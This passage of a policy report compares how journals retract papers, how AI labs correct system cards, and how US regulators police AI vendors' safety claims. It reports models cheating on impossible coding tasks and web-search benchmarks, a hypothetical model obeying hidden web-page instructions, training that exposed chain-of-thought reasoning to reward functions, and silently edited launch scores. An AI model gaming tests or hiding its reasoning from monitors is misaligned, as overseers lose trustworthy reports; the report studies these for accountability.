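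Someone would also have to check that the details were true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. The same lack of expertise would affect rules on safety tests.

The independent bodies that STREAM relies on for sensitive details could do part of an editor's job. They would need the right to refuse to issue a statement when a lab's account was incomplete, and to announce the refusal publicly. The lab could still release its model, but its customers would know that an outside expert had asked for the missing information and not received it.

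## How journals correct and retract papers

Even a complete report can turn out to be wrong, and scientific journals have a small set of standard notices for telling readers when this happens. The most widely used guidance on these notices comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer points out that COPE is not a regulator, so editors can follow its advice loosely. COPE revised its retraction guidelines in September 2025 and issued separate guidance on expressions of concern, which warn readers about a paper while its problems are unresolved.

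### Choosing between the notices

An editor who hears that a paper is wrong needs to know whether readers can still rely on its findings, and whether there is enough evidence to decide.

| Notice | Are the findings still reliable? | Are the facts settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Yes, the error is small and leaves the conclusions intact | Yes |
| Expression of concern | Unclear | No |
| Retraction | Usually not | Yes, or clear enough for the editor to be confident |

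Suppose a journal had published the test in which Larkspur obeyed 9 of 2,000 hidden instructions. If the researchers had miscounted and the true number was 10, a correction would be enough. If most of the web pages had never loaded, so Larkspur never saw their instructions, the journal should retract the paper. If a reader reported that the logs looked altered, and the company needed four months to recover the originals, the journal should publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

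According to COPE guidelines quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an expression of concern is appropriate when doubts about a paper are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but the editor can't yet choose between a correction and a retraction. The journal may later leave the paper unchanged, correct it or retract it. The doubts may also remain unresolved, and COPE allows the notice to become permanent. This is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when the original data no longer exist, but Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) complained that these notices could linger indefinitely and leave researchers unsure what to make of the paper.

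The name "expression of concern" may also discourage editors from using the notice early. A reader who commented on COPE's *Expressions of Concern* (2018) argued that "concern" implies something is wrong, when often there is only an open question, so editors wait until the investigation is over and readers no longer need an interim warning.

A retracted paper's findings may still be correct. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research and compromised peer review among the grounds for retraction. The grounds also cover reviews whose conclusions depend on studies that journals have since corrected or retracted.

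Some publishers use "withdrawal" for a paper they pull before the final version appears, and others use it loosely for a retraction. NISO, a US standards body, recommends in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024) that publishers define their terms publicly. It reserves "removal" for the rare cases in which a publisher takes down the full text and keeps only the record that the paper existed, such as after a court order or to protect someone's privacy.

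### Why honest mistakes can lead to retraction

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) apply to programming errors as well as invented datasets, because the two can make a finding equally unreliable. The guidelines say retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors".

Judging the paper separately from its authors also lets editors act sooner. An editor can often show that a table contains impossible values without knowing how they got there. COPE leaves questions of intent to the authors' institution, but tells editors not to wait for the institution's findings once they are confident that the article is unreliable.

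Intent still matters to readers because it affects how far they should trust the researcher's other work. A researcher who made one honest mistake is probably no less reliable than anyone else. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, part of the rules of an international committee of medical editors, states that after a fraud, nobody can assume the author's earlier papers are valid. The committee suggests that editors ask the author's institution to vouch for those papers, and allows editors to retract them. Readers therefore need a retraction notice to give the reason, even if they already know not to use the paper.

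### How a notice reaches people who find the paper elsewhere

ICMJE says the retraction notice should explain why the journal is retracting the article. Ideally the authors sign it, but the editor can issue it alone if they refuse. The original stays available, marked "retracted" on the abstract, full text and PDF, and the article and the notice link to each other. Readers can then see what was wrong and work out which later studies relied on it. COPE adds that notices should be free to read, and that the editor, not the publisher, should normally make the final decision, which limits the influence of business interests.

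Many people never visit the journal's website, because they find papers through databases or in their own reference software. A retraction has to travel through several systems to reach them:

1. The journal publishes the notice as a separate item with its own DOI, a permanent identifier for a document.
2. The publisher registers the notice with Crossref, a non-profit that stores the records behind these identifiers, and links it to the original paper.
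3. Databases, library catalogues and reference managers collect the updated record.
4. Each service displays a warning beside the paper.

Publishers can also add Crossref's Crossmark button to a paper's web page so readers can check the paper's current status. Crossref (2023) dropped its fees for Crossmark and encouraged all its members to register their corrections and retractions.

Publishers don't always record retractions correctly. According to NISO, some give the notice and the retracted paper the same identifier, which makes it hard for software to tell them apart, and some delete a paper's record instead of updating it. Many others don't register the retraction at all. Science Editor (2024) reported that Crossref's members had registered just under 14,000 retractions by September 2023. That month, Crossref acquired and made public a separate database compiled by journalists at Retraction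 Watch, partly to fill what Crossref called "critical gaps" in its coverage.

Two sources can also disagree about whether a paper has been retracted. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero described a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on December 1, 2025. About four months later, Zotero still showed no warning. The user suspected that Zotero relied only on the Retraction Watch database, which did not yet include the paper. Papers can also be wrongly marked as retracted. A 2026 discussion on Crossref's forum is about whether this happened in the records of 18 Elsevier articles.

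### How long retractions take and whether people notice them

Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch database figures reported by 文 (2026) in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Nature*. This figure measures how long flawed papers go unmarked, not how slowly editors work. A 2.4-year delay could mean that nobody noticed the flaw for two years and the editor then took five months, or that the editor received a complaint in the first week and ignored it. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, so outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart. Including that date in each notice would fix this, and the US National Academies recommended in November 2026 that journals disclose it.

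National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* also proposes deadlines. An editor would assess a complaint within four weeks. By 12 weeks, the journal would have published a final or interim notice, or would be deciding what to do. Most cases would be over within 25 weeks. The investigation of the replication paper by Protzko and colleagues took more than seven months, so it would have missed that target. COPE gives no deadlines and asks editors to publish a retraction as soon as they are confident that one is necessary. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many flawed papers, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague. He said journals should publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, whereas publication can now take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the guidelines set no time frame because the time needed to decide whether to retract varies so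 widely. Grey's proposal allows for that variation, because his limit would start only once the editor had decided.

A prompt notice helps only if people see it. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimated that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. The other 95% don't necessarily rely on a false finding, since some authors may have finished writing before the notice appeared and others may have cited the paper for a minor point. But readers of those citations get no warning, so a retracted result can continue to look like accepted evidence.

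Even readers who find a notice may learn little from it. Chescheir said that a notice sometimes states only that the journal has retracted the paper, "if you even get that much information out of it". A 2018 analysis in *Science*, quoted in slides for a National Academies study, found that nearly 40% of notices mentioned no fraud or other misconduct. Notices that give no reason would also count towards that 40%, so the figure doesn't show what share of retractions result from honest error.

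### Preprints and the paper MIT disowned

Many AI papers first appear as preprints on arXiv, a free site where researchers post work before peer review. Its moderators screen submissions but do not check the findings, so no editor has approved the paper or is responsible for retracting it.

An author who finds a mistake in an arXiv paper can post a new version. The old one stays online with its own number and date, so readers can see exactly what an earlier citation referred to. An author who loses confidence in the whole paper can withdraw it, which adds a version containing only a notice and normally leaves the earlier ones readable. arXiv does not require authors to list their changes, whereas Anthropic lists changes to its system cards in changelogs. A reader who wants to know whether version 3 fixed a typo or reversed a finding may have to compare the files.

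This system depends on the author's cooperation. In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with help from AI. Newspapers covered the result and leading economists praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

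MIT could investigate the paper, publish its verdict and direct the student to withdraw the preprint. But it understood that arXiv accepted withdrawal requests only from authors, and the student had not submitted one, so MIT had to ask arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. arXiv later did. The paper had not yet passed peer review, so there was no journal article to retract. MIT also could not remove the 44% figure from the articles and talks that had already repeated it.

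MIT also said that student privacy laws and its own policies prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review. Readers learned that they shouldn't trust the data, but not whether someone had invented them, mislabelled them or failed to document where they came from. The statement was incomplete as a retraction notice because it gave no specific reason. It was still useful because it told people to stop relying on the paper without requiring MIT to publish a finding about the student's conduct.

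### Reducing the stigma of retraction

A researcher who finds a serious mistake in an old paper has little incentive to report it. Probably nobody will notice if she stays silent, but if she reports it, the word "retracted" will appear beside her name, as it does beside the names of people who invented their data. Randy Schekman, the biologist who chaired the National Academies committee, described this as a huge psychological barrier, according to 文. The committee wants journals and universities to treat correction as a normal part of science, and to keep the editor's review of a paper separate from any inquiry into misconduct. The editor and the investigators would still share information, because each may hold files the other needs.

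C. K. Gunsalus, an expert on research ethics, said the deadlines and the more active search for errors were sensible, but cautioned that some of the committee's other recommendations repeat familiar norms that are hard to enforce. Telling scientists that retraction isn't shameful won't change much if hiring committees still treat it as shameful.

The Academies had planned to release their report on November 19, 2026, but paused it because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, an article on an Israeli science site, reported that the journal *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies explained in their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) that the cited works were real and that the errors did not affect their relevance. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody had run a final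 check on them. The Academies verified every citation, corrected the mistakes and published the report on November 24.

The Academies' statement is a good model for an honest correction, because it covers what was wrong, how it happened, whether it affected the content and what the organisation will change. It could have been more specific, since it mentions only "a limited number" of faulty citations and doesn't credit whoever spotted them. COPE suggests naming people who raise concerns, with their permission. The mistake was also easy to admit, because the Academies had far less to lose than a scientist whose main result no longer holds.

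Another proposal, made by Alberts and colleagues in *Science* in 2015, is for journals to replace "retraction" with "voluntary withdrawal" for honest errors and "withdrawal for cause" for misconduct. They hoped this would reduce the stigma of voluntary withdrawal and increase that of withdrawal for cause, according to a quotation in the slides for the National Academies study.

An editor often has to act before anyone knows which label is right. Readers continue to use a bad paper while the journal waits for the university to decide, but a journal that chooses early may accuse an innocent author or give a dishonest one the gentler label. Reporting an error voluntarily also doesn't show that it was honest, since an author may do so because they expect to be caught. A neutral heading with a factual explanation avoids most of these problems. The notice could state who found the error, when they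 reported it and whether an investigation is still open, and the journal could add the university's findings later.

When an honest error changes a paper's conclusions, a journal can also retract the paper and publish a corrected version in its place. NISO lists this practice, "retraction and republication", among the variations its guidance must accommodate. It gives authors a practical reason to report mistakes, since they still end up with a valid paper, and it shows readers the corrected result with a clear warning about the old one.

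## How AI labs correct their safety documents

AI labs publish their own safety documents, so they correct them by editing the text and, at best, listing the changes at the front. Journals instead publish a separate notice for each correction, which databases can pick up. The labs' lists mix serious errors with trivial ones. For example, Anthropic's changelog for its Claude 4 system card lists the change of a semicolon to a comma, followed by a correction of wrong results from a test of cheating.

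The lists also mix corrections with updates. A statement needs a correction only if it was wrong when the lab published it. If Larkspur's makers discover that it obeyed 14 hidden instructions, not nine, they owe readers a correction. If they retrain Larkspur and it then obeys only three, they should publish an update, and the old figure is still true of the old version. The difference matters most to people who have relied on the original statement, because only a correction means they relied on something false.

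| What changed | Type | Who found the fault | How long the original stood | Where the notice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4: scores on "impossible tasks" | Correction | Not stated | Over three months | Changelog |
| Claude Opus 4.5: training data for a benchmark | Correction | Not stated | Under a day | Changelog |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: web-search scores | Correction | Anthropic | About a month (Opus) and 17 days (Sonnet) | Changelogs |
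| GPT-6 Astra: HealthBench scores | Correction | Not stated | 19 days | Change log |
| Claude Opus 4.6: how much of its reasoning training had exposed | Correction | Anthropic | Until the release of Claude Mythos Preview | A document about Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's February rating for known weapons | Correction | Anthropic | About six months | August risk report |
| Anthropic's rating for misalignment | Update | No fault | About six months | August risk report |
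| Claude Fable 5: description of a safeguard | Update | No fault | Two days | Changelog |
| GPT-6 Astra: scores in the launch post | Silent edits | A journalist | Hours | A news article |

### Wrong test scores

The Claude 4 error was in a test that gives the model coding tasks it can't complete honestly and measures how often it cheats. Anthropic published the right figures on August 5, 2025, in a document about its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the Claude 4 card until September 2. For four weeks, the two documents gave different results for the same model, with no sign in the older one that its figures were wrong. A lab can avoid this by correcting the old card on the day it publishes the new figures.

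In March 2026, Anthropic lowered several scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved cheating detector had flagged answers that the models reached in unintended ways, such as by finding leaked solutions.

| Model and set-up | Old score | New score | Answers newly flagged | What Anthropic did with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked them all wrong |
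| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran the questions without the leaks, and 8 were still right |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked them all wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran the questions without the leaks, and 5 were still right |

"Corrected" is a better word for these scores than "updated", the word Anthropic used. Better detection is a kind of new evidence, but the models had cheated before Anthropic published the cards, so the original scores were already too high.

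Because Anthropic gave both scores and the number of answers, readers can check its arithmetic. In the single-agent test, Opus's score fell by 0.24 points for three answers and Sonnet's by 0.71 for nine, so each answer is worth about 0.08 points. In the multi-agent test, Opus lost three answers (11 − 8), which matches its fall of 0.24. Sonnet lost six (11 − 5), which should have lowered its score by about 0.47 points, but it fell by 0.55, the equivalent of seven answers. A discrepancy of one answer hardly matters, but readers could not have found it from a vaguer notice.

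The choice of method made a bigger difference. Marking all 11 of Opus's flagged multi-agent answers wrong, which is stricter than rerunning the questions, would have lowered its score by about 0.87 points. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up for each model, so the scores it reported for other set-ups may still count some answers obtained by cheating.

OpenAI gave less detail when it corrected the HealthBench scores. In its change log, it attributed the error to a misconfiguration but didn't state the old scores, the new ones or whether they had gone up or down. Someone who had quoted an old score would need a saved copy of the card to find out how wrong it was.

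OpenAI handled another change on the same day better. It had revised some of its alignment tests, so it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, where readers can compare them with the old results. Two weeks earlier, it had removed a chart from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded, saying this was "to reduce confusion". New readers of the card can't judge whether the chart was confusing or wrong.

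A lab can also weaken a claim without changing any numbers. On September 9, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, explaining that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This was always true, and OpenAI presented it as a clarification. But people who read the card in its first six days saw a more reassuring version, and they would learn of the change only if they came back and read the change log.

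Some corrections fix the model's name rather than its score. In June 2026, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Before the correction, readers could have attributed results from Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to Mythos 5.

### Claims about how a lab trained its model

Outsiders can rerun some tests, but they can't watch a lab train a model, so they usually depend on the lab to find and report mistakes in what it has said about training.

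Anthropic corrected a mistake well in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. It had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test questions. Its correction, made on the day of the model's release, described both the wrong statement and the right one. It also pointed out that the published scores came from a separate, semi-private set of questions that it had not trained on, so readers could see at once that the mistake didn't affect the scores.

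A more important claim concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Labs read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, which works only if the model has no incentive to disguise its intentions. During training, a reward function scores the model's work, and the model learns to do more of whatever scores well. If the reward function's input includes the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good even when it is planning something else.

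On December 5, 2025, eleven days after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic added a paragraph about chain-of-thought training to its system card. According to the changelog, the paragraph clarified that the company had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". The entry is listed between a new link and a corrected caption, so a reader could easily miss that the card now contained another safety claim.

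Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three occasions when Anthropic did expose its models' reasoning in this way. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| Models | What happened | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Oversight in training could see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether to prevent this | Its pilot risk report |
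| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | The Opus 4.6 card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error exposed it, in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview | The risk update for Mythos Preview |

None of these incidents involved Opus 4.5, so they don't contradict what Anthropic wrote about that model. But Opus 4 came before Opus 4.5, so the word "continued" is accurate only if Anthropic meant a practice it adopted after Opus 4.

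In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported a tiny exposure of the model's reasoning. It later disclosed, in a risk update for Mythos Preview, that a second, larger error had also affected Opus 4.6. The changelogs for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had no entry about this error in March 2026, before Anthropic disclosed it. A company that still uses Sonnet 4.6 has little reason to read a risk update for a different model. A correction like this therefore needs a dated notice in every affected card, as well as in the newest document.

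Redwood Research argues that the repetition shows that Anthropic's processes are inadequate, because the small error in Opus 4.6 should have prompted a search for similar ones. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward function's inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the chance that 100 random episodes include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. But the person inspecting them would still have to know that visible reasoning was a problem.

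The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the small error. By the rule of three, ruling out an exposure rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean samples, so a lab would need an automated check. Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in a training episode and seeing whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks, though it admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

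Redwood's criticism is narrower than its title suggests. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on its models' written reasoning when it argued about risk, and so had less reason to protect that reasoning. A Redwood researcher also guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. The accidents are better evidence of how carefully Anthropic checks its training than of how dangerous the models are.

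### Two ratings that rose to "low"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic changed two ratings from "very low" to "low". One was a correction and the other an update, but they are easy to confuse because the wording is identical.

The correction came after a gap was found in Anthropic's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its answers. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off. It had also switched off the logging, so suspicious exchanges never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

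Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were off. In August, it acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low". The original rating was therefore wrong when Anthropic published it. It went uncorrected for about six months, including roughly four after the gap had closed.

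The correction doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web's account doesn't mention staff reading any transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, so the finding appears to depend on how well the model recognises dangerous conversations.

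Anthropic raised the rating even though it concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It explained that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound, because the February rating depended on the filters working, and a failure that went unnoticed for eleven months is evidence that Anthropic would be slow to notice others.

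Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of cybersecurity incidents, SiliconANGLE reported, and these came to light only after February. The February misalignment rating was therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, unlike the weapons rating, for which Anthropic had overlooked a whole group of users.

According to The Next Web, most news coverage led with misalignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, covers both changes and calls the change to the weapons rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". That change would have been harder to overlook if Anthropic had put it under a heading such as "Correction to our February report" and placed a matching notice at the top of the February report.

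### When the product changes

Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5, it rewrote the card's description of a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic (2026) explains in the changelog that it had changed how the safeguard behaves. In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5 now hands such requests to an older Opus model, and users see which model answered. The original description had matched the original product, so this was an update rather than a correction.

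Anthropic listed the passages it had changed, which helps anyone comparing the two versions of the card. But the entry leaves out what the first version of the safeguard did and why Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic also removed a footnote on the alignment of models with the first version of the safeguard, saying it was "no longer relevant". The footnote is still relevant to people who used Fable 5 in its first two days, and to researchers who want to know what Anthropic thought was ready for release. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic kept its discussion of how the first version affected the model's welfare and marked it as describing that version. It could have kept and marked the footnote too.

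OpenAI more often publishes a separate document when a model changes. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it issued a new card that refers to the original for the safeguards. The original remains a record of the July release, but readers have more documents to find. Someone looking up GPT-6 Luna, for example, would need the appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card in September, an October update covering Luna and Sol, and an addendum dated October 29. OpenAI lists the last two on its Deployment safety page, among cards for unrelated products.

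OpenAI also puts dated notes beside the passages they affect. In the GPT-5.6 card, the paragraph on GPT-Red, the attack-finding model, begins "Added August 3, 2026". Readers who follow a link straight to that section will see the note even if they never scroll up to a list of changes. Near the front of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI states that on April 24 it added information about safeguards for developers who build on the model.

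Correction notes can be confusing when OpenAI copies text from one document to another. The GPT-5.6 card is dated July 9, but it includes a note dated June 27 in which OpenAI says it updated some charts to combine data consistently. The note probably comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which came out on June 26. Naming the document and the charts in the note would have prevented the confusion.

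### Silent edits and replaced files

Labs are less careful with launch posts, which more people read. In early September 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement. Several scores had changed within hours, and some had changed back by the next evening.

| Result | First archived copy, September 3 | Later that afternoon | Evening of September 4 |
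|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 was about 10 points in the first copy, 20 in the second and 15 the next day.

The edits don't show that OpenAI was trying to mislead readers. Some were unfavourable to the company, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance", and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and set-up. Neither statement explains why a hallucination rate halved and then doubled again in a little over a day.

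Anka Reuel, who led the work on Evaluation Cards, and Mike Hardy, another Stanford researcher, told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and didn't include the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is more than chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considered last-minute changes normal but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could do this by adding one line under the table in the launch post.

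Corrections to PDFs are also hard to track. In its Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic links to the Opus 4.6 card at two different web addresses, which suggests that it uploads each revision as a new file. If the old file stays online, anyone with the old link can keep reading the uncorrected version without knowing a newer one exists. If Anthropic deletes it, nobody can check what changed. Journals avoid both problems by giving each paper one permanent identifier and linking every notice to it.

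A lab could instead keep every version at its own web address and put a link to the latest one on the first page. METR (2026) does something similar with its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report. Both reviews have an appendix listing the differences between them.

Outside trackers can catch changes that a lab doesn't announce. ConductAtlas (2026) saves copies of companies' documents and publishes a dated hash of each version, so anyone with a copy can confirm which version they have. In August 2026, it detected a change to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5.5 card. The change was a link to a different news item, and the text on safeguards was the same.

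Trackers also make mistakes. In September, ConductAtlas recorded another change to that page, but this time its software had misread menus and other page elements as part of the document. It withdrew the record on October 8. The notice, ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026), is more informative than some of the labs' own entries. It states what the record had claimed, why it was wrong, when ConductAtlas had rechecked it, and that the error was ConductAtlas's and not OpenAI's.

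A tracker records only what is online when it checks. A daily check of the Astra post could have missed the first version, since OpenAI changed the scores within about three hours. Tracking also can't show whether a change is a correction or an update, because that depends on what the lab knew and when. Trackers are most useful for checking the lab's own list of changes.

### Why the labs that disclose most can look worst

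Nearly all the corrections in this area come from Anthropic and OpenAI documents, and Anthropic's are the most alarming. This doesn't show that Anthropic is the least careful lab, because the number of errors the public hears about depends on how many a lab finds and discloses as well as how many it makes. A lab that makes 10 serious mistakes and reports eight will look four times worse than one that makes 40 and reports two.

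Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear in the table, but we can't tell from this whether they make fewer mistakes or correct them less openly. Forlini recalls one dispute from 2025, when Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing a version it did not release. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged". A changelog would have been a much better way for readers to learn of the error than a remark from a former employee after the company's denial.

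Anthropic's August report somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company, despite the bad news in it. He had expected mistakes at least as serious, but had not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them all. His better opinion depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. Redwood thanked Anthropic for its openness but criticised its processes. These reactions matter because a lab that suffers for every admission has a reason to stop looking for problems. The filter gap would probably still be secret if Anthropic had not chosen to publish it. Its competitors may have similar gaps that they have never searched for, and Anthropic said it discloses such failures partly to prompt them to check.

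Disclosing a failure doesn't excuse it. Disclosures are an unreliable way to compare labs, but it is fair to compare a lab with its own past. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning again after an earlier error of the same kind, which is a poor record even if every other lab's is worse.

Outsiders can also estimate how many mistakes a lab has not disclosed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose Larkspur's makers have disclosed 24 mistakes in their safety documents. Independent reviewers then find 10 mistakes, six of which the company had already disclosed. The company disclosed 60% of what the reviewers found, so it has probably disclosed about 60% of all the mistakes, which puts the total at roughly 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The true number will be higher if both sides tend to find the same easy mistakes, such as mislabelled charts. The method also works only for mistakes that reviewers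 could have found, and careful reading would not have revealed that the filters were off.

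## Vendor safety claims and the laws against misleading statements

A hospital that buys software to draft its doctors' notes is unlikely to receive a system card with it. Many AI vendors make safety claims on product pages, in brochures and in sales calls, with no technical report to support them, so outsiders can check even less than they can with an AI lab's claims. In the United States, however, companies have long been legally required to have evidence for such claims before making them.

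### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its policy on advertising evidence (FTC, 1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies the company has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company can therefore break the rule with a claim that turns out to be true. Evidence gathered later doesn't excuse the violation, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

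How much evidence a company needs depends partly on how it words its claim. If it advertises that "tests prove" a claim, it must have tests that prove it. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The company also needs evidence for claims that its advertisement only implies, if that interpretation is reasonable.

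All three sentences on Larkspur's launch page would be risky under this rule. Larkspur followed nine of the 2,000 hidden instructions, and a buyer could reasonably take "ignores" to mean that it follows none. The claim about permissions is based on replayed conversations, so the company would have to persuade the FTC that experts accept such replays as evidence of how Larkspur behaves in an office. The claim about the monitor is false because the monitor doesn't exist.

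The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, calls that last mistake a "premature availability claim." Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, lists such claims among the recurring problems the division has found in AI advertising. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers can cite them. Fleischaker also notes that the FTC requires the same evidence for claims made to businesses, such as hospitals, as for claims made to consumers.

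### Pieces, IntelliVision and Workado

Regulators have used these rules against several AI vendors. Each of the three below settled, so no court decided whether its claims were false.

| | Pieces Technologies | IntelliVision | Workado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Software that drafts clinical notes | Facial recognition | Detector of AI-written text |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | "Zero" gender or racial bias | Over 98% accuracy |
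| Regulator's view of the evidence | Rate "likely inaccurate" | No adequate support | About 53% accuracy on non-academic AI-written text |
| Outcome | Agreement with Texas, September 2024 | FTC order, January 2025 | FTC order, 2025 |
| Term | Five years | 20 years | 20 years, with exceptions |

Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Healthcare Dive. This equals one in 100,000, so the two figures differ only in the words "critical" and "severe", which a buyer would need Pieces to define. By the rule of three, supporting either figure would require someone able to recognise such errors to check about 300,000 outputs and find none.

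The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the rates might have deceived hospitals. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces paid no penalty but agreed to disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' known limitations. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead of explaining them.

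Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate. It said that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations, not whether its products were safe, and that no industry-wide scale exists for classifying such errors. The point about the scale is fair, but it makes publishing the definitions more important, because hospitals can't look them up elsewhere. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025. The agreement is due to run until about September 2029 unless Texas ends it early, which Pieces has been able to request since the first year ended.

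IntelliVision's claim of zero bias was harder to support than any error rate, because no finite test can establish a zero. The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that results from a US government testing programme undermined the accuracy and bias claims. The FTC's final order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it "possesses and relies on competent and reliable testing". In this report's terms, those claims must now be based on demonstrated results. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* lists the order as in force.

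Workado's 98% accuracy figure might have been defensible for a narrower claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the model behind its AI-text detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the detector was right only slightly more often than chance.

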